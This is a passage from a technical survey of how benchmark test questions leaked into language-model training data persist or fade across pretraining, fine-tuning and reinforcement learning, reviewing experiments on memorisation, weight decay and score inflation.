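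Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied names that occur in the documents a model reads but not in the responses it should give. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on hospital discharge summaries, then showed it the text just before each name and the name's first letter. The fine-tuned model completed 91 names correctly and the base model 25. However, both produced only 15 different names, so the fine-tuned model was mostly repeating the same ones more often. Keeping names out of the responses also differs from leaving the prompt out of the loss, so the study is only loosely relevant to masking.

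Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) complicate the simple picture in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They gave OLMo 2 13B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. The model wrote questions, many of which closely matched examples from its fine-tuning data. In one case it reproduced an arithmetic question with the same numbers, correct option and worked solution, changing only the wrong options. Comparing strings of characters missed most such matches, because small changes like these greatly lower the measured similarity.

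OLMo 2 may have learned those questions before fine-tuning. Barbero and colleagues found that the model was much more likely to reproduce an example if the pretraining or mid-training data contained similar ones. If those earlier stages trained the model on every token, they could have taught it the question wording that fine-tuning did not. Because a public benchmark's questions may well be on the web, a model contaminated only by the answers in fine-tuning could still recognise the questions.

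### Which recipes mask the question

Masking prompts is normal in fine-tuning. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) calls it common practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it, with code for a widely used training library, on the grounds that training on prompt tokens wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. *Closing the Loop* also masks prompts in mid-training.

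Some recipes keep the prompt in the loss. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compared this with masking the prompt, using Llama 3.1 8B and 30,000 synthetic examples. The average score was 39.4 with the prompt in the loss and 38.7 with it masked. Without English and French, the averages were 31.8 and 29.7. The differences are small, but they led the researchers to leave masking off in their later experiments.

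Developers can also choose something in between. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and response tokens separate weights. Apart from a normalising factor, its loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\lambda_p \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(q_i \mid q_{<i}) \; - \; \lambda_r \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_j \mid q, a_{<j})$$

Setting $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$ gives answer-only training, and setting both to 1 gives question-and-answer training. The paper argues for intermediate weights on the grounds that a model which never learns from prompts may struggle with unfamiliar ones, while full weight on responses can make it overfit to common response patterns.

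An earlier study, *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024), found that the best prompt weight depends on response length. Models fine-tuned on short responses did best on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks with a prompt weight between 0.01 and 0.5. OpenAI's fine-tuning service once let customers set this weight, but the company had removed the option by the time of the study.

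Benchmark answers are often short, so an honest developer who fine-tunes on similar material has a reason to leave some weight on the prompt. With $\lambda_p = 0.1$, the 28 tokens of the scarf question would together count for 2.8, compared with 6 for the answer. None of these studies measured how well a model memorises questions at such weights, though doing so would lower its training loss.

This is general practice, and the largest AI companies may train their own models differently. An outsider can't tell from a finished model's parameters whether the questions were masked in training. That setting also matters more than the name of the stage. Olmo 3's developers joined questions and answers into plain text for mid-training. If the loss there covered every token, as in pretraining, the model would have learned the wording of a test question overlooked in that data, whereas masked fine-tuning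 on the same question would have taught it only the link to the answer. A developer who wanted to hide contamination could also mask the questions in mid-training.

### When the answer is a chain of reasoning

Many fine-tuning responses now contain a full solution instead of a bare answer. For the scarf question, the response might read: "Let the hat cost h. The scarf costs h + 210, so together they cost 2h + 210 = 220. Then 2h = 10 and h = 5."

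The response now repeats parts of the question, including the figures 210 and 220, so those parts count in the loss even though the question does not. The experiment with codes suggests that this would only weakly restore the model's memory of the question, because the model can copy the figures from the prompt without memorising them.

A long solution is also harder to reproduce verbatim. If the model predicts each token correctly with probability $p$, it reproduces all $n$ tokens with probability of about $p^n$. At $p = 0.99$, that is 94% for 6 tokens, 37% for 100 and 2% for 400.

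Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, observed this decay in small models (34 to 344 million parameters). They put as many as 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, with its written solutions, into the pretraining data. Scores stayed near the baseline with ten copies or fewer and jumped at about 100.

The effect of solution length depended on temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At low temperatures, heavily contaminated models recited long solutions almost as reliably as short ones. With 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Apparently, one wrong token was enough to stop the model from reciting the rest of a memorised solution.

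These models had memorised little more than the text, since their scores fell back to the level of uncontaminated models when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. A model that can already do algebra, however, can leave the memorised wording, finish the calculation in its own way and still arrive at 5. Training on full solutions could teach a large model some method along with the answer, which would make the gain harder to classify as pure score inflation. The experiment cannot settle this, because its models were too small to solve the problems and were trained on questions as well as answers.

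### Reinforcement learning on test questions

Because reinforcement learning supplies no text to imitate, it is less obvious what a leaked test question could leave behind.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to the scarf question, of which 4 end in the correct 5€ and 12 in 10€. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A common family of methods compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. The correct answers are 0.75 above average, so training makes their tokens more probable. The wrong ones are 0.25 below, so their tokens become less probable. After several rounds, the model nearly always uses one of the solutions that led to 5€. It has stored a preference among its own solutions without ever seeing the official one.

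If all 16 answers are wrong, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reinforce answers the model already sometimes gives, whereas fine-tuning can teach it an answer it would never have given. A developer who wants to cheat on the hardest questions would therefore gain more from fine-tuning.

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* tested whether models store such preferences. The researchers put half the problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, into a reinforcement learning run and kept the other half out. They did the same with two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle. Then they asked the model to solve each problem, showed it its own solution and asked for a different one.

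On problems from the training run, the model tended to follow the same line of reasoning in both solutions. The researchers measured this by comparing the model's uncertainty at each token of the two solutions. The similarity separated seen from unseen problems with an average AUROC of 70% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 64% for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, where 50% is chance. Measures based on the probability of the model's responses averaged between 42% and 53%. Training left a weak but detectable trace, which appeared in how little the model's reasoning varied rather than in familiarity with the text. The training algorithm made little difference to the result, with three algorithms giving AUROCs of 60% or 61% in a smaller Qwen model.

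*LaRA* (2026) examines how the internal values in each layer of a model change when researchers hide parts of a question or replace it with a similar one. This method separated trained from untrained questions better than methods that use only the model's output. The result supports the idea that reinforcement learning changes how a model processes the questions it was trained on.

Barbero and colleagues found that a model can learn the wording of its training questions even when no reward depends on predicting it. They studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model made by applying reinforcement learning to a Qwen2.5 base model. When they gave it the opening of its usual prompt, it produced some of its training questions word for word, followed by reasoning and the right answer. It also assigned many training questions a higher probability than the base model did, in some cases about 10⁻⁵ compared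 with 10⁻¹¹.

The researchers could not explain the increase. The model may have learned to follow that opening with mathematics questions in general, which would raise the probability of any such question, seen or unseen. Another possible reason is that rewarded answers often restate the question. Since even 10⁻⁵ is a small probability for a whole question, Qwen may have already memorised the questions it reproduced word for word during pretraining.

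Earlier contamination seriously complicates experiments with Qwen models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found strong signs that Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had memorised benchmark problems, probably from the web. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) then trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for incorrect answers. Its accuracy on six benchmarks still rose substantially, while that of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B stayed low. Rewards for wrong answers can hardly teach a model the right ones, so the paper concludes that training made it easier for Qwen to retrieve answers it had already memorised.

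A higher score after reinforcement learning on test questions is therefore weak evidence that the model memorised anything during that stage. The generated logic puzzles are a cleaner test because they could not have been in any model's pretraining data. The similarity between a model's two solutions still identified the puzzles used in reinforcement learning with an AUROC of 63% to 67%, so reinforcement learning does cause some memorisation, though much less than 30 exposures in fine-tuning caused in Llama.

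## How much later training erases earlier memorisation

A model can forget what it has memorised as it trains on other data. The argument for fine-tuning as the source of contamination assumes that this forgetting removes most contamination from pretraining but little from fine-tuning.

### Early studies of forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on a new task, and researchers have studied this since the late 1980s. In 2022 two groups examined how long a language model remembers particular passages while it continues to train on text of the same kind.

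In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained a partly finished model once on a batch of new text, then resumed its normal training on WikiText-103, a set of about 103 million tokens. They tracked the share of the batch's tokens that the model predicted correctly. This share fell quickly, then more slowly, and levelled off at what they called the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. Training on the batch several times raised the baseline by around a percentage point, and spacing the repetitions out made almost no difference.

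Part of that baseline probably reflects general prediction ability rather than memory. A language model correctly predicts many tokens of text it has never seen, and larger models do so more often, so the share of correct predictions would stay above zero even if the model had completely forgotten the batch.

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, avoided this problem by using strings of random tokens, which no model can predict without having been trained on them. They inserted the strings between 1 and 100 times into the training data of a 110-million-parameter language model, which was trained for a single pass over a large web corpus. As in the experiment with bank codes, they measured exposure, which is 1 at chance level. In this model, exposure reached 2 and returned to 1 within 10,000 steps. In a speech recognition model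 trained on each string 20 times, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after the strings stopped appearing, and to about 2 over the next 40,000. Exposure took longer to fall for strings that had been repeated more often.

Tirumala's group found a level below which memorisation did not fall, while Jagielski's group found that it could disappear. The different measures may explain this, but so may the training data. Tirumala's models trained on the same small dataset many times, while Jagielski's language model always trained on new text.

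### Contaminated pretraining runs

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments with benchmark questions in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They measure the length of training in "Chinchillas", where one Chinchilla is 20 training tokens per parameter. The unit is named after a DeepMind model whose developers found that about this ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. For a model with 124 million parameters, one Chinchilla is about 2.5 billion tokens. Developers now usually train for much longer. For example, OLMo-7B, an early predecessor of Olmo 3, was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, or 17.5 Chinchillas.

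The researchers pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, PiQA, MMLU, WinoGrande, Social-I-QA, BoolQ and ARC-Easy. They removed near-duplicates so that training on one question would not reveal the answer to another. Of the roughly 44,000 questions left, they held out 10,000 and inserted the rest, with their correct answers, at random places in a corpus of educational web pages, using 4, 12, 36 or 144 copies of each. They then trained four models from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens for its size, and measured score inflation by comparing each model's accuracy on the inserted and held-out questions.

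| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | Inflation with 4 copies (points) | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 44.5 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 43.3 |

With 144 copies, every model answered 95% or 96% of the seen questions correctly. Inflation in the last column falls with model size only because larger models do better on unseen questions, which leaves them less room to gain. The researchers estimate that a single copy could add as many as three points for the 774-million-parameter model, although one copy of 10,000 questions makes up only 0.003% of its training data.

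Longer training reduced the score inflation from contamination. Twelve copies of the benchmark data raised the smallest model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, but had no measurable effect at 15 times that optimum. However, longer training changes two things at once, because the copies become a smaller share of the data and the model has more time to forget the ones it saw early.

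To isolate forgetting, the researchers gave the smallest model all of its contaminated data between the first and second Chinchilla and only clean data afterwards. After one more Chinchilla, the model still did better on questions it had seen than on unseen ones, at every number of copies. After five, this advantage had disappeared even for questions with 144 copies. The smallest groups had 2,000 questions, so the test could have missed an advantage of about one percentage point. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model retains no trace of the questions, and some kinds of later training can restore the effect of contamination after it has disappeared.

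The clean data had to be new to erase the memorisation. When training after the contamination repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the difference in loss between seen and unseen questions levelled off above zero. This supports the explanation that Tirumala's baseline came partly from repeating a small dataset.

The researchers also compared questions by where their randomly placed copies fell in training. Inflation was lowest for questions whose copies came mostly early and highest for those whose copies were spread evenly through the run, even higher than for those with mostly late copies. Tirumala and colleagues had found almost no benefit from spacing, but in their experiment the model was also trained repeatedly on its other data.

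To test a larger model, Bordt and colleagues added four copies of every question from four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After another 25,000 steps on the normal training data, 13% of the training that remained, the model had lost 87% of that gain. Scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy were no longer significantly higher than before the contamination, while HellaSwag and PiQA were still inflated by about two points.

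OLMo-1B forgot faster than the larger model, losing 96% of its 15-point gain after 1% of its remaining training. Stretching its forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the models' parameter counts, made it nearly match the larger model's curve. A model with ten times as many parameters may therefore need about ten times as many tokens to forget the same leaked data, though two models are weak evidence for such a rule.

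*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the main contamination experiment while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Four copies spread through the run inflated accuracy by about one point, and 144 copies inflated it by 19. The one-point effect is consistent with the earlier finding that light contamination fades in long runs. The 19-point effect shows that this much training does not remove heavy contamination if new copies keep arriving.

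### How weight decay shrinks old updates

These experiments cost too much to repeat on the largest models, so Bordt's group looked for a way to estimate forgetting from a model's training settings. They used weight decay, a small shrinking of all the parameters at every step, which developers include because it tends to make training more stable and the model better on new data. AdamW, the training algorithm in these runs, changes the parameters $\theta$ at step $t$ as follows:

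$$\theta_t = (1 - \gamma_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \gamma_t g_t$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The term $g_t$ is the direction of change computed from the current and recent batches. If a test question is in the batch at step $t$, $g_t$ is where the model stores what it learns from it. After two steps, the parameters are

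$$\theta_2 = (1-\gamma_2\lambda)(1-\gamma_1\lambda)\,\theta_0 - (1-\gamma_2\lambda)\,\gamma_1 g_1 - \gamma_2 g_2$$

The second step has shrunk the first update by a factor of $1-\gamma_2\lambda$. Every later step shrinks it again, so after $T$ steps

$$\theta_T = w_0\,\theta_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\gamma_t g_t, \qquad w_t = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

The product $w_t$ is the cumulative weight decay, the fraction of the update from step $t$ that is still in the parameters at the end. Because $\log(1-x)\le -x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, $n$ later steps with an average learning rate of $\bar\gamma$ give

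$$w_t \le e^{-\lambda\bar\gamma n}$$

An update therefore shrinks to a fraction $\varepsilon$ or less once $n$ reaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(\lambda\bar\gamma)$.

In a pretraining run with a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, each step removes 0.003% of every earlier update. Shrinking an update to 1% of its original size therefore takes $4.605/0.00003$, or about 153,500 further steps. By contrast, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning with the same decay and a learning rate of 0.000008 multiply the update by $e^{-0.0008}$, so over 99.9% of it remains. Many fine-tuning runs use no weight decay, and then the whole update remains.

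The formula describes how an update decays, which can differ from how memorisation fades. Later updates can cancel an earlier one long before it has decayed away. An early update can also have lasting effects after its own term in the formula has vanished, because it changed the starting point for all later training.

Bordt and colleagues therefore compared the formula with measured forgetting. They continued training their contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four strengths of decay. Stronger decay made the model forget sooner, on time scales from about a hundred steps to tens of thousands. In all four cases the model lost its advantage on seen questions faster than the formula predicted. It also forgot without decay, though more slowly. In that run, a significant advantage remained on the questions with 144 copies after five Chinchillas.

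OLMo-7B's result supports the same conclusion. At the pretraining settings in the example above, 47% of an update would remain after 25,000 steps, but the model kept only 13% of its gain.

Cumulative weight decay gives a cautious estimate of forgetting, and computing it requires only the learning rates and the decay strength. By this estimate, updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had almost disappeared by the end. For Llama 3 405B, this was true of only the first 10%, if Meta used a weight decay of 0.1, as the researchers assumed.

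### Early and late contamination in Hubble

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether it matters when contaminated data appears in training. The Hubble models are open, have one or eight billion parameters, and were made for research on memorisation. The researchers inserted test questions, book passages and invented biographies into the pretraining data, using 1 to 256 copies of each item. In six runs of the one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, they limited the insertions to a single half or quarter of training.

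The final model did not retain material inserted only in the first quarter of training. Models retained more when the material was inserted only in the last quarter than when the same copies were spread throughout training. The researchers also tested the models at intermediate points, using Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences with 256 copies each. Memorisation rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked when insertion stopped and then declined.

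Hubble also provides an independent check on the decay formula. The learning rate peaked at 0.0004 and fell to 0.00004 over 48,000 steps, with a weight decay of 0.1. The formula implies that between 35% and 53% of each update from the first quarter of training would remain in the parameters at the end. Yet the model had lost the material from that quarter, so forgetting was again faster than the formula predicts. For updates from the last quarter, at least 93% would remain under the formula.

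The advantage of late copies seems to conflict with the finding of Bordt and colleagues that models remember evenly spread copies best, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Bordt's group scattered all copies at random and compared questions whose copies happened to lean towards the beginning or the end of training. In Hubble, the last-quarter run packed every copy into the final quarter of training, so the copies arrived at four times the usual rate and the model had little time to forget them. Even spacing may help a model remember more than a slight lean towards the end does, but not more than a concentrated burst just before training stops. In both experiments, early copies had the least effect.

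The Hubble team also varied the amount of clean data, training the eight-billion-parameter model on either 100 or 500 billion tokens with the same insertions. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. On nearly all the tests, the model trained on more data needed more copies to reach the same level of memorisation. With 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA.

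### Dose and order

*The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses dilution to explain why leaked test questions raise scores a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others. It attributes the difference to capacity, which is the number of parameters, and to what it calls incentive, which is how much the training loss falls if the model memorises the test. The paper uses a dose-response curve, an idea from pharmacology, with the test set's share of the training tokens as the dose and benchmark performance as the response. Model size determines how strong the response is.

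The results of Bordt's group fit this account well. They trained each model on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for its size, so the largest saw 13 times as much data as the smallest, and four copies made up a thirteenth as large a share of it. The largest model still gained 15.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the smallest, because it had far more capacity. When the group kept model size fixed and increased the data, the gain from 12 copies eventually disappeared.

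The account also suggests why fine-tuning could be an effective place to cheat. A file of 10,000 short test questions is about half a million tokens. That is less than 0.00001% of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data, but about 0.001% of the roughly 45 billion tokens the model trained on after mid-training, a share some 130 times as large. Answer-only training complicates this comparison because the questions no longer count in the loss. If the test answers are single numbers and the other responses are long chains of reasoning, the test's share of the loss could be much smaller than its share of the text.

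Hubble's first-quarter and last-quarter runs had the same dose but opposite results, so dose cannot be the whole explanation. *The Contamination Paradox* concerns test sets mixed into a pretraining corpus, where copies arrive throughout the run and order matters less. Comparing pretraining with fine-tuning requires knowing both the dose and how much training followed it.

Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments on small models show dilution in MATH, a benchmark where the model has to write out a solution. They trained for 1 to 16 Chinchillas and kept the number of leaked copies the same, so the extra tokens were all new text. The extra training lowered the loss on the test solutions in uncontaminated models but raised it in heavily contaminated ones, which means that dilution outweighed the general improvement there. This happened above about 32 copies with 34 million parameters and at a single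 copy with 93 million.

Schaeffer's team take this to mean that larger models lose the advantage of contamination more easily, but larger models also gain more from each copy, so they have more to lose. OLMo-7B needed several times as many tokens as OLMo-1B to forget, which suggests that larger models do not forget faster in general.

### Which results carry over to fine-tuning

None of these experiments put test questions into a language model's fine-tuning data and then measured how much memorisation survived later training stages. Bordt and colleagues studied only pretraining, and they expect less forgetting in fine-tuning on a small dataset. Any claim about whether contamination from fine-tuning lasts is therefore an inference from pretraining results.

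The amount of training that follows supports the inference. OLMo-7B took 25,000 steps to lose 87% of its gain. If each step used about four million tokens, as in OLMo-1B, that was roughly 100 billion tokens. All of Olmo 3's stages after mid-training together used less than half that amount. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning run had 120 updates. Even at the pretraining settings in the worked example, 120 steps of weight decay would remove less than 0.4% of what the model had learned in fine-tuning.

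Repeating the training data should also make memorisation last longer. Bordt's group found that forgetting stalled when the model trained repeatedly on the same data. With three passes over the fine-tuning data, as for Mellum2, the model would see any test question in that data three times, and after the first pass none of the surrounding text would be new.

However, if the later stages are too short and gentle to erase contamination from fine-tuning, they may not erase contamination from the end of pretraining either. In the worked example, weight decay during fine-tuning leaves over 99.9% of every earlier update in place, whichever stage it came from, so fine-tuning would have to remove the memory in some other way.

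Later training erases less memorisation when its learning rate is low. Jagielski and colleagues trained an image classifier and cut the learning rate to a tenth partway through. The model forgot images inserted just before the cut more slowly than images inserted just after it, because the later updates were too small to undo what it had learned at the higher rate. Fine-tuning also usually uses a lower learning rate than pretraining, which should protect what the model memorised in pretraining. This protection may be weaker for the last pretraining data, since developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining too.

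Test questions on the web are also unlikely to appear only at the start of training, because developers shuffle web documents beforehand. If a question has four copies at random positions, the chance that at least one falls in the last quarter is $1-0.75^4$, or 68%. With ten copies, it is 94%. For OLMo-7B, the decay estimate predicts near-total forgetting of copies seen in the first 40% of training, but the chance that at least one of four copies falls later is 97%.

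A copy outside that part may still be forgotten, because models forget faster than the estimate predicts. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, four scattered copies had little effect. But training data can contain many copies of a popular benchmark, and Bordt's group used only exact copies in its experiments. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for most CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's training data. If reworded versions reinforce one another, counting exact matches could greatly underestimate a question's effective number of copies. Nobody has measured how quickly a model forgets a question it has seen in many wordings.

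It is also uncertain how much the largest models forget, because they may train on too little data relative to their size. Bordt's smallest model had forgotten everything after five Chinchillas of clean training. The Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is less than two Chinchillas for the 405-billion-parameter version. Five would take about 40 trillion tokens, so a model of that size may never get that much clean training. For the 70-billion-parameter version, 15 trillion tokens is over ten Chinchillas, but that does not guarantee complete forgetting, and some base models of 2026 can still recite test sets.

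Fine-tuning can still erase more memorisation than the decay formula suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues took models that had seen the MATH test set in pretraining and fine-tuned them on the benchmark's training problems, in the same format. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies in pretraining, but raised it for models that had seen more than ten. The latter models lost part of the text they had memorised while learning something general about such problems, since fine-tuning improved their predictions on altered problems they had never seen in 14 of 17 settings. Yang and colleagues similarly found that extensive fine-tuning removed the advantage of contaminated code models.

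The content of the later data therefore matters as well as its amount. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces the forgetting of duplicated passages in the Pythia family of open models to other training data that pushes the parameters in conflicting directions. Fine-tuning on problems similar to the test may produce many such conflicts, because the model has to give different answers to questions that look alike. If so, a short stage of closely related data could erase more memorisation than a long stage of unrelated text.

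Later training could also erase memorisation of test questions that enter during fine-tuning, if it uses clean problems of the same kind. A developer who wanted to keep the inflated score would do best to add the test data to the last stage in which the model can learn the answers, or to keep it in the training data until training ends.

Mid-training has some of the same advantages, since each leaked file makes up a larger share of its smaller dataset and the stages after it are short. Memorisation of a file added there would still have to survive fine-tuning on similar questions, and the evidence is most divided about that case. In Olmo 3, one file's share of the 100 billion mid-training tokens would be about half its share of all the data that followed.

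## Whether fine-tuning brings back contamination from pretraining

Bordt and colleagues tested base models and found that training on clean data had removed their advantage on leaked questions. Post-training might bring that advantage back. If it does, test questions that got into pretraining can still raise the final model's score.

### Memorising an answer and using it

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, drew a distinction between memorising a test item and exploiting it. They used BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They pretrained it on Wikipedia text mixed with items from SST-5, a benchmark in which the model rates sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. Each leaked item was a sentence with its correct rating. The researchers put 1,000 test items into the pretraining data and kept another 1,000 out. They then fine-tuned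 the model on the benchmark's training split and compared its accuracy $A$ on seen and unseen items before and after:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{memorisation} &= A_{\text{before}}(\text{seen}) - A_{\text{before}}(\text{unseen}) \\ \text{exploitation} &= A_{\text{after}}(\text{seen}) - A_{\text{after}}(\text{unseen}) \end{aligned}$$

Before fine-tuning, the model had to fill in a hidden rating. Afterwards it did the task as usual, so exploitation is the score inflation that would appear in a published result.

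A model can remember test answers and gain almost nothing from them. With 200 copies of the test data among 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies among 600 million tokens, memorisation was still 15 points, but exploitation was less than 1.

Conversely, exploitation exceeded measured memorisation, reaching 17 points, when all the leaked items came in the first third of pretraining. Magar and Schwartz suggest that the model had "implicit" memories that the memorisation test, in which it filled in the rating, did not reveal. Items in the last third produced fairly high memorisation but no exploitation, partly because the learning rate fell during training. When the researchers kept the rate constant, late items produced more of both. In the Hubble experiments late copies lasted best, but those tests used base models, which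 had not been fine-tuned, so the two results may not conflict.

Results from BERT are weak evidence about current models. Fine-tuning BERT for classification normally adds a new output layer, so the model has to connect a memorised rating to a new kind of output. Current models produce the same kind of output before and after fine-tuning. Magar and Schwartz also included the benchmark's training split in the pretraining data, which may have made it easier for fine-tuning on that split to bring back memorised test items.

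### Five copies followed by 23 billion clean tokens

Kocyigit and Yildirim studied the same question in more recent models. They continued pretraining four open base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, on 25 billion tokens each. The data was about 59% educational web text, 26% mathematics problems with solutions and 15% code. They trained two versions of each model, one with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets scattered through the first 2 billion tokens and one without any copies.

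Both versions then went through post-training on the benchmark's own training split, which contained no test questions. The researchers tried two methods separately, with about the same number of updates:

- **Fine-tuning** on worked solutions, with the question left out of the loss.
- **Reinforcement learning** with GRPO, a method that compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. In mathematics, a correct answer earned 2 points and good formatting earned smaller amounts. In code, most of the reward depended on the share of tests that the program passed.

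The contaminated 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores rose sharply while it was training on the copies, then fell back to the clean version's level. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated and clean versions of all four models scored almost the same. After post-training, the contaminated version led by more than 2 points in every reported case except the smallest Qwen model fine-tuned on GSM8K. That same model also had the largest lead, 4 points, evidently after reinforcement learning. In the other models, the lead was larger after fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. For code, the paper reports only the larger models because the smaller ones gave noisy scores.

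These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. For two versions with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ test questions, Kocyigit and Yildirim calculate a 95% interval that extends this far on either side of the measured gap:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If both versions score about 60%, the interval for the gap between their scores is 3.7 points either way. For MBPP, which has 500 test problems, it is 6 points either way at scores of about 40%. Most of the individual gaps could therefore be due to chance. The formula probably overstates this part of the uncertainty, because it treats the two scores as independent even though both versions answer the same questions.

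However, the interval leaves out variation between training runs, which can produce different scores from the same data if their random seeds differ. Magar and Schwartz found that exploitation depended on the seed used in fine-tuning, and that two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were also among the three that performed worst on unseen items.

The agreement across models is better evidence than the gap in any single pair. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated version scored higher on GSM8K in all four pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, that would happen one time in 16. The result is suggestive, and it would be much more convincing if it held in repeated runs with other seeds.

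The "clean" Qwen models may also have been trained on the test questions before the experiment began, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* found signs of contamination in that family. Earlier exposure would affect both versions equally, but five new copies of the questions might help a model that has partly memorized them more than one that has never been trained on them. The Gemma models showed a similar pattern, so earlier exposure is probably not the whole explanation.

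### Score inflation and real improvement

The leaked questions came with worked solutions, so they could have taught the models some mathematics or programming as well as the answers. To check this, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions, and HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. Neither was in the data they added. For mathematics, they compared the contaminated version's lead on the two benchmarks:

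$$d = \Delta_{\text{GSM8K}} - \Delta_{\text{GSMPlus}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the contaminated version's score minus the clean version's, and $d$ is $\Delta$ on GSM8K minus $\Delta$ on GSMPlus. If the contaminated version leads by 3 points on GSM8K and 0 on GSMPlus, then $d = 3$, which suggests memorised answers. If it leads by 3 points on GSM8K and 2 on GSMPlus, then $d = 1$, which suggests that most of the gain carries over to new questions.

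After fine-tuning, the lead grew on the leaked benchmark but stayed the same on average on the unleaked one. After reinforcement learning, it grew on both, though less on the unleaked one. The pattern was the same for code. Larger models had a larger $d$ after fine-tuning and a smaller one after reinforcement learning, in one case below zero. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that fine-tuning mostly brings out memorised answers, while reinforcement learning can turn leaked material into more general ability. They suspect it helped that the leaked solutions were of good quality and that the leaked copies used the same prompt as the later tests.

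The prompt could explain more of this difference than they allow. Their fine-tuning data used the same prompt as the test, so the clean version also practised with it. Their reinforcement learning used a different prompt for mathematics, with tags around the reasoning and the answer, so only the contaminated version had seen benchmark questions in the test format. That could help it on both GSM8K and GSMPlus. However, the base models showed no such advantage, which is evidence against this explanation.

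GSMPlus is also a poor test of whether a gain is general, because its questions are edited versions of GSM8K questions. Some would count as semantic duplicates of the leaked items, so a model could benefit from having memorized the originals. HumanEval is more independent of MBPP, but its problems differ in difficulty.

### Larger doses of MATH

In the MATH experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, each copy of the 5,000-problem test set replaced an equal amount of web text, so contamination did not change the length of a training run. The researchers shuffled the copies throughout the dataset.

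Scores jumped only at about 100 copies, but a single copy pushed the loss on the test solutions below the lowest level that the team estimated a clean model could reach with any amount of computation.

The loss and the score behave differently because these models relied on recitation and had to get a long series of tokens right. For a solution of 200 tokens, if a model gives every correct token the same probability, the figures are:

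| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Chance of reciting the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 82% |

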